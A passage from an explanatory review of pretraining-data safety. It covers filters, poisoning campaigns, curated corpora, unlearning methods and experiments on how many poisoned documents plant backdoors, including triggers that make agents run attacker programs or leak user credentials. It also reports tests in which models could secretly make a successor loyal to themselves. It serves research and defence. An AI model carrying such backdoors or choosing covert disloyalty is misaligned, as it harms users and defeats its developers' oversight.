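| Data auditing | The training data | Filters for poisoned text; records of origin; methods for tracing a behaviour back to documents |
| Model auditing and evaluation | The model, during and after training | Tests of its behaviour; examination of its parameters |
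| AI control | The model in use | Live monitoring; limits on what it may do unsupervised |

Data auditing includes filtering and keeping provenance records. Banerjee and Aarne want better filters, but they argue that in a corpus of trillions of tokens, even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poisoned data to matter. Mavroudis told Fortune he wants developers to treat data as manufacturers treat their supply chains, by checking sources more carefully, filtering more aggressively and testing the finished model more thoroughly.

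The filter also needs protection. Banerjee and Aarne would keep its design secret to stop poisoners from testing their text against it, and would split the work among separate teams so that few employees understand the whole filter. They admit that this slows the work and gives those few employees a lot of power. They would also plant known malicious samples in the data from time to time. If the filter stopped catching them, someone might have sabotaged it.

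This secrecy is a problem for anyone who also wants disclosure, because outsiders can't judge a filter they know nothing about. EleutherAI could test its filter so thoroughly because it controlled every part of the experiment and published the details. Banerjee and Aarne lean towards secrecy because they are thinking about spies, but someone more worried about careless developers would probably lean towards disclosure.

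Banerjee and Aarne say that all four approaches are underdeveloped and that many of the security measures would slow developers down enough to discourage them from adopting any. Their plan also addresses only some of the ways data can be unsafe. A genuine virology paper with a complete record of its origin would pass every integrity check, and a model could still learn dangerous things from it. Developers would still have to decide which dual-use knowledge to leave out.

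### Who is trying to poison AI models

Many people are trying to corrupt what chatbots say, but it's often unclear whether their material reaches the training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page ranking technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself first. He had made up the whole ranking, and leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours.

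The chatbots almost certainly found the page through live web search, not in their training data as Schneier's title suggests, because no developer collects, filters and trains on a new corpus in a day. Filtering pretraining data wouldn't prevent that kind of error, which can disappear when the page is removed. False information that a model learns in training stays in its parameters even after the page is gone.

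The best-known claim of poisoning through training involves the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that the model dropped its safeguards when a user mentioned Pliny's work, even without an internet connection. Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreak specialist, had earlier published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub, and Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them.

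This is possible, but they describe no comparison with a model that hadn't seen the collection, and no confirmation from DeepSeek. The request might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. DeepSeek could at least check whether the collection was in its corpus, if it kept good enough records. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless list the case as an established attack. Around the same time, Pliny also claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text planted online months earlier. The Stack reported that, by Pliny's own account, that text reached the model through its search tool.

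Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in January 2026, targets AI training. It asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its organisers as wanting to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that the people involved work for large American AI companies. According to Red Hot Cyber, there are five of them, and they drew on Anthropic's finding that a small number of documents can change a model's behaviour.

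Neither report describes an effect on any model. Anthropic's finding may not help the project much, since it was about planting a backdoor, which is a narrower goal than making a model worse at programming in general. Public code contains many bugs, and models still learn to program from it.

A Reddit group with similar aims, r/poison, had 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) mentions one success, an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo that falsely reported Donald Trump's death from rabies. Here too, the false story seems to have reached the AI through search.

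In China, companies pay for this kind of manipulation. The newsletter datayuan, in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, describes firms that flood the web with promotional text so that chatbots recommend their clients' products. The newsletter calls this data poisoning but notes that any chatbot with web search switched on is an easy target, which suggests that much of the manipulation works through search results rather than training data.

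The Chinese government has responded to both problems together. On 30 April 2026 its internet regulator announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI that included checks on the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among that year's new targets. *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, asks AI companies to screen data more strictly and to use data they can trace and verify, so it includes both main positions.

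The commentary gives no example of a model that anyone had altered through training. The enforcement figures in OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) do not provide one either. They cover more than 5.6 million posts and 49,000 accounts that authorities removed or penalised for harmful AI-generated content such as misinformation and impersonation, not for poisoning training data.

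The largest known attempt is probably the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read the sites, and researchers suspect that they are aimed at AI systems. According to heise's *Poisoning training data*, the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers.

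Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

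Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to very specific questions about subjects that reputable outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to these "data voids", in which a search finds little except propaganda, and see little evidence that the network had corrupted the models. Their explanation of the citations is convincing, but the experiment can't show whether the network had also affected training. They note in an appendix that all four chatbots could search the web and determined when to do so. A false claim learned in training might also appear mainly in answers to obscure questions, where the training data contained nothing else on the subject.

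Some developers have acted without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites from the training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. They blocked whole domains, so they didn't have to work out which of the network's articles were false.

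## Other positions: trusted sources only, keeping bad data under control, adding good data

TildeOpen's developers blocked whole domains, judging sources instead of individual articles. Some researchers go further and build a corpus only from sources they chose in advance. Others keep the harmful text and either control what the model learns from it or add better text. Most of this work is compatible with filtering, and some of these researchers also build filters, but they don't treat removing bad data as the main task.

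### Corpora built from chosen sources

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of mostly English text from 30 sources. It includes research papers, court decisions, old books, computer code, Wikipedia and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose.

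Checking the licences was difficult because people often repost copyrighted work under licences they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues left out a source unless they were confident that the copyright holder had granted the licence. They included some ordinary web pages, which they found by searching 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons notices. Such a notice may cover only one picture on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those that licensed all their content. The gardening blog would be included only if it was one of those sites.

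Common Corpus is larger, at about two trillion tokens, and covers many languages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Corpus* that the vast majority of its documents come with a source address and a licence, which is some of the provenance that people who distrust raw data ask for. But teams that agree on using only trusted sources can still disagree about which ones to trust. Much of Common Corpus's scientific text comes through OpenAlex, a research catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because its licence information was unreliable.

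Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each corpus. The Common Pile model beat those trained on Common Corpus and two other openly licensed collections on every test. It also beat a model trained on FineWeb on tests of academic knowledge, but the FineWeb model did better on most other tests and was clearly better at common sense. The researchers note that the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

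They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests. A version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2, although the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests.

The main objection is therefore scale. Common Corpus is about a fifteenth the size of Microsoft AI's pretraining data. The experiments show that openly licensed text is enough to train a model that matches a small model from 2023, but not that it would be enough to train a leading model today.

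A licence also lets people use a text but doesn't show that the text is harmless, and both teams still ran toxicity filters. The Common Pile includes openly licensed papers from PubMed Central, an American archive of medical research, so a model could learn dual-use biology from it. It takes Wikipedia from published snapshots of the kind that Carlini and colleagues found an attacker could vandalise with well-timed edits. It also includes GitHub discussions, where anyone can post. Its makers have good reason to trust the licences, but trustworthy licences give little protection against poisoning.

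The Swiss model Apertus follows a looser version of the same idea. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, started with ordinary web datasets, including FineWeb, and removed sites that opt out of AI crawling. They applied the opt-outs retroactively, removing those sites' pages from every crawl since 2013. English lost more text than other languages.

Honouring site owners' crawler blocks respects their wishes but may do little for safety. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that outright blocks covered about 5% of C4 and disproportionately affected high-quality sources. A propaganda network that wants AI developers to collect its articles has no reason to block their crawlers. Honouring the blocks could therefore slightly raise the share of unreliable text in the remaining data.

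### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues argue in *Safety Pretraining* (NeurIPS 2025) that a model needs some exposure to harmful material, much as children learn about violence and injustice in a classroom.

They first scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores so that the system was less likely to miss something harmful. A language model then rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 into formats such as lectures and podcasts, adding context about why the subject was sensitive. For example, one web page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota with almost no explanation. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child.

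The team turned texts that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. It also turned these conversations into articles, so that the training data would include the same moral lessons outside a chat.

They also kept unsafe text in the corpus but inserted a special marker, which they called a harmfulness tag, at random points in it. The tags amount to 5% of the text's length. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful material. When the finished model writes, developers can have software consider several possible continuations, discard the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and choose among the rest.

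All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through ordinary chat training, which included examples of refusals. After this training, they all refused nearly every harmful request. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
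| With rewritten text | 33.6% |
| With rewritten text and refusals | 25.1% |
| With rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| With all of these and the harmfulness tag | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text did slightly worse than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues say this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference might just be variation between training runs, but the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is much less likely to be. The tag also had to be there from the start. When the researchers added it only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

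However, mathematics problems are a mild test. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models from this project to comply with harmful requests, filtering gave only a slight advantage. Rewriting also handles dual-use knowledge poorly, because a laboratory method is just as useful in a lecture as in a scientific paper.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, developed a related method for dual-use subjects. They put a marker on hazardous sentences during additional pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to predict the answers to dangerous questions when the marker was present and to refuse otherwise. Without the marker, the model answered about 18% of hazardous questions correctly and kept 93% of an ordinary chat model's MMLU score. But the knowledge is still in the model, and someone who downloaded it could presumably add the marker themselves, so the method seems better suited to models that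 companies keep on their own servers.

### Why some toxic data might help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the benefits of exposure more directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

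Before any correction, training on 4chan text made the models more toxic. On one set of prompts, the model trained without 4chan data scored 41 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, and the model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 50. The researchers then applied steering, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the model away from it as it generates text. Weak steering lowered the first model's score to 36 and the second's to 16.

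They think a model that has seen plenty of abuse forms a clearer internal concept of it. In a model that has seen little, the concept overlaps with unrelated ones, so it is hard to suppress toxicity without damaging something else. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on the most 4chan data.

Other corrections gave mixed results. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought toxicity down to 39 for the model trained without 4chan text and 27 for the model trained with 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the two models scored almost the same (39 and 38). Strong steering cut the 10% model's score to 3 but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Steered models became more toxic again as the share of 4chan text rose above 10%, and Li and colleagues warn that the best share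 for any other model would have to be found by experiment.

They describe C4 as "completely clean", although Mendu and colleagues found that about 2% of its pages were toxic. The comparison is therefore between a little toxic text and a lot, and a developer who trains on web text may already have some of the benefit. An open-weight developer would also be taking a risk, because users could turn off the steering and be left with a ruder model than filtering would have produced.

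### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

Training on abusive material might teach a model to recognise abuse, but the danger with weapons knowledge is that the model learns it at all. Another group of methods trains the model on dangerous material but confines what it learns to a part of the model that developers can remove.

Normally any text can change any of a model's parameters, so knowledge of virology spreads through the whole model. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed that text on a chosen subject change only a small group of parameters reserved for it, which the developer sets to zero after training.

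Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 700 million parameters by marking just 20 tokens related to virology. Removing the reserved parameters made the model worse at predicting biology papers, and much of the damage remained after they retrained it on virology text. The model also got worse at predicting words they hadn't marked, so the reserved parameters had learned more about virology than the 20 labels covered.

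That could be useful if a filter is unreliable, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this with an improved version of the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and aimed to remove its Spanish. They labelled most of the Spanish but left a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. If a filter had missed the same text, a model trained on the filtered data would have learned from all 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved parameters, their model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

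The labelled text seems to make the reserved parameters specialise in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues measured the changes and found that unlabelled Spanish then mostly changes those parameters too. In models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, the larger the model, the less Spanish leaked into its other parameters.

In a more realistic test, they removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a filter that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better at the related sciences than the strictly filtered one. Their model and the strictly filtered one each took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology. A model that had unlearned biology after training took 13 million. The method needed about 5% more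 computing power to reach the same general performance.

This partly answers the objection that no filter can catch everything, because the filter no longer has to. But it works only if the missed text resembles the labelled text. A poisoned comment about French cars looks like any other comment about cars, so there is no reason to expect its influence to end up in the parameters reserved for poison.

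In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million parameters a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Developers can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A vaccine laboratory could use a version with virology switched on, while the public version has it off. Switching modules off removed knowledge about as well as training separate models on filtered data. For the five versions compared, training separate models took five times as much computing power.

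The modules did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured how much of a removed subject remained by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted text on that subject as well as the model being tested. That point came 85% of the way through training for filtering and 60% for the modules. The 60% partly reflects general knowledge of English, which is much of what it takes to predict a virology paper.

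They also tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that the gap between having a module and not having it grew with model size. However, their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in EleutherAI's main attack, and they expect a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the knowledge.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company collaborated on the research but has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, an objection that applies equally to filtering.

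These methods all require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move dangerous knowledge within models that already had it. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. They added new experts, trained them on the hazardous subject while training the old ones to do without it, and then removed the new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, on the WMDP-Bio questions fell from 83% to 32%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, it rose to 43%, compared with 78% for the best of nine unlearning methods.

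The comparison is less reassuring for open-weight models. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer restores the removable experts for fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards. Someone who downloaded the public version would fine-tune it without those experts, so any new knowledge would be stored in the remaining parameters.

Glarou and Jaggi used the material a filter removes to train a model to be worse at medicine, alternating these steps with normal training on the filtered corpus. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model trained only on the filtered corpus. If this holds for larger models, developers who throw away what their filters catch are losing useful training data.

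### Adding text about well-behaved AI

The simplest alternative is to leave the bad data in and add good data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text about AI. The web has many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict such text might learn to expect this behavior from an AI and then behave that way itself.

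The team, which included Kyle O'Brien, used EleutherAI's unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model as its baseline. For a second model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. For two others, they left the web text unchanged and added invented news stories, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the training data. These texts showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions and behaving badly in one set, or behaving well and explaining why in the other.

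Each test question gave the model a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers had written documents to match some of the questions and held out another 1,503 that had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any chat training.

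| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. A model given both treatments did about as well as one given only the good examples. The result on the questions without matching documents shows that the model hadn't just memorised the right answers to particular scenarios.

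The comparison may overstate the advantage of adding good text over removing bad text, because the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, and the added documents covered the same kinds of dilemmas as the test. A fairer comparison probably wouldn't reverse the result.

The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the bad one half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% could mean that a model has no preference. The models are also too small to carry out complicated tasks, so the researchers could test only which action a model picked, not what it would do if it had the chance.

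The benefit lasted through chat training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, which is close to what Li and colleagues found with 4chan data.

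Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well, so developers could try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Adding the examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, although the team lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and check how much of the drop was due to chance.

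The good examples didn't help with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues also don't think the good examples make filtering unnecessary. They would still consider removing detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching.

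## How much bad data has to slip through to matter

Every filter misses some bad data, so its value depends on how much harm the missed data can do. If harm depends on the share of bad data in the corpus, a filter that removes nine tenths of it should prevent much of the harm. But if a small, fixed number of documents can cause the harm, the remaining tenth may be enough, which strengthens the case for treating raw data as untrusted. Experiments support both possibilities, but for different kinds of harm.

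### A backdoor that took 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) inspired the Poison Fountain project. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, poisoning a large model would take an enormous amount of text, so the threat would shrink as models grow.

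Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

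The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Those tokens made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Two other backdoors followed the same pattern. One made an existing model switch from English to German. The team planted the other during fine-tuning to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on that backdoor.

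Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why such small shares can be enough. They analyse an artificial neuron simple enough to solve exactly, and calculate how strong (roughly, how conspicuous) a trigger must be for a given share of poisoned data. If the model can't learn new features of its data, the required strength scales with the inverse square root of the share, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can, as modern networks can, the strength scales with the inverse fourth root, and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Because the required strength still depends on the share, the theory explains why a small share can be enough but not why the number of poisoned documents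 needed stays constant.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. Gibberish is easy to notice and not very useful to an attacker. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They didn't test whether any backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Their largest corpus, at 260 billion tokens, was less than a hundredth the size of Microsoft AI's.

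### More harmful backdoors seem to need more

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could be useful to an attacker and survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

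With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. The team gave the finished 4-billion-parameter agent 32 attempts at each test request. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the agent produced the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests, and in an average of 51% of single attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, those figures were 10.5% and 2%. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a developer running only those tests would have seen nothing wrong.

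The 0.1% rate is roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, and smaller amounts had much less effect. In single runs, 250 documents had no effect at any model size. With 2,500 documents, the finished agent produced the command for at most 1.4% of requests. With 50,000, it did so for between 0.6% and 20.8%.

These counts are not directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, because the documents here were much shorter, about 200 tokens each. In total tokens, 2,500 of them are close to the 250 documents that were enough to train a model to produce gibberish. But a 1.4% success rate is far from a reliable backdoor, so the amount of poison an attacker needs seems to depend on the behaviour. It also depends on the success rate the attacker will accept, since 1.4% might be enough for someone who has to compromise only one machine among thousands.

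For this kind of backdoor, it is less clear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus determines the outcome. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.025% of a smaller corpus, and 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.01%. The difference may be due to share, but a single run is weak evidence, since three runs of the larger model with identical settings and ten times as much poison ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

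Evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is also mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Hu and colleagues' backdoor came from pretraining, and preference training barely weakened it. The earlier origin may be why it lasted, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

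### When harm follows the share

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how unsafe training images affect an image generator in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on seven collections of captioned images, which differed in size and in the share that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, for example for showing nudity, violence or self-harm. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to draw out unsafe images, and used the same classifier to judge the results.

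| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

(The 412,000 and 829,000 include repeated copies of the original 96,000.)

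When the same 96,000 unsafe images were part of a training collection of about 8 million, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% for a collection of 1 million. Cutting the number of unsafe images to 12,100 while keeping their share at 1.2%, as in the larger collection, made no statistically significant difference. The smallest collection, with 100,000 images, led to more unsafe outputs than its share of unsafe images would predict. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that it is too small to train a good model of any kind.

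Every model trained for the same number of steps and so processed about 25.6 million images, counting repeats. A model with 1 million images to learn from saw each one about 26 times, while a model with 8 million saw each about three times. Each unsafe image in the smaller collection therefore had far more chances to affect the model. To test whether this repetition mattered, the team trained another model on a collection with 0.6% unsafe images and then doubled the length of its training. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This supports the team's view that the share of unsafe images matters more than how often they are repeated, but the team tried only one doubling, in one run, and limits its claim to models with a fixed training budget.

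An imperfect filter can reduce unsafe outputs, but it has to be fairly good. Cutting the unsafe share of the training data from 9.6% to 5% reduced unsafe outputs by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero reduced them by four. A filter that caught half the unsafe images in a badly contaminated collection would therefore achieve little. One that caught 90% would reduce a 9.6% share to about 1%, which by these figures should bring unsafe outputs down to around 20%.

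The effect also varied by type of image. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection, the largest category, but accounted for only 0.8 of the four points that the unsafe images added. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Hateful and self-harm outputs showed no clear relationship with the share of unsafe images, perhaps because they depend more on context than on knowing what something looks like.

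Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, but even the model trained on no known unsafe images produced unsafe outputs 16.6% of the time. Because the filter might have missed some unsafe images, the team added three more classifiers and removed every image that any of the four had flagged. This discarded another 14.7% of the images but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Training on real photographs instead of mostly AI-generated images raised the rate to 23.1%. The most likely explanation for the unsafe outputs is that a model can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful image. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained to ignore unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%, a larger reduction than stricter filtering achieved.

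Later training undid some of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that the four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the cleanest model and from 26.4% to 32.2% for the most contaminated large model. The cleanest model was still safer, but the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, including at drawing unsafe images in response to hostile prompts. Before fine-tuning, all seven models produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time on ordinary prompts, so filtering helped almost entirely against people who wanted unsafe images.

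Some harms in text also grow with the amount of bad data. Graf and colleagues measured how far planted comments shifted a model's preference between two names, such as two car makers. In a 65-million-parameter model, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens shifted the preference by 3, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. By these figures, a filter that removed 99% of the planted text would cut an 18.6-point shift to 3. Later fine-tuning on ordinary conversations left about 40% of the effect in that model and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The agents' backdoors, by contrast, lasted better in larger models.

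*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies general damage, meaning how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when part of its training data is corrupt. The paper finds that this damage is roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The exponent *a* determines how much an imperfect filter helps. If *a* were 1, removing 90% of the poison would remove 90% of the damage. The same filter would remove 68% of the damage if *a* were 0.5, and 99% if *a* were 2.

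Halder and colleagues prove that *a* should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly as the poisoned share rises. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, and they suggest this is because models learn a lot from rare examples, which are hard to separate from poison.

### Why both findings can be true

A trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so clean text does little to correct what a model learns about it. Even a billion pages of gardening blogs contain no evidence about what should follow the trigger. The poisoned examples only need to appear often enough for the model to learn from them. Ordinary data does affect a model's general tendencies, however. Every picture of a person, clothed or nude, affects how an image generator draws people, so the result depends on the balance between the two.

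In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found both effects in one set of experiments. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they tried to teach an agent to leak a user's credentials when a trigger was present, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and neither did 750 poisoned examples when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, regardless of their share of the data.

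But the share of poisoned examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the model learned the bad behaviour, and the clean examples taught it to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

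The image and text studies also tested very different proportions of bad data. The smallest nonzero unsafe share that Friedrich and colleagues tried was nearly 4,000 times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter text model. They weren't looking for triggers, and their results don't show that image models are immune to small attacks like the one Carlini and colleagues tried on their copy of LAION-400M.

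Neither study tested dual-use knowledge. EleutherAI's blocklist was also imperfect, but a model trained on the filtered data scored near chance on biology questions asked without answer options. For dual-use knowledge, a good but imperfect filter seems worth having.

### What an attacker would have to plant

Suppose a backdoor needs a fixed number *n* of poisoned documents to reach the model, and the filter has recall *r*. On average, a share of 1 − *r* gets past the filter, so the attacker must place *n*/(1 − *r*) poisoned documents in the raw data. The table applies this formula to the gibberish backdoor and to the agent backdoor at the 0.1% rate.

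| Documents that must survive | Needed at 90% recall | Needed at 99% recall | Needed at 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (gibberish) | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 500,000 (agent) | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |

At 1,680 tokens per document, 25,000 documents contain 42 million tokens and 250,000 contain 420 million. Even the larger amount is 0.0014% of a 30-trillion-token corpus. Banerjee and Aarne use the same calculation to support their doubts about filters, but they assume 1,150 tokens per document and a hypothetical corpus of 100 trillion tokens. They get 29 million and 287 million tokens.

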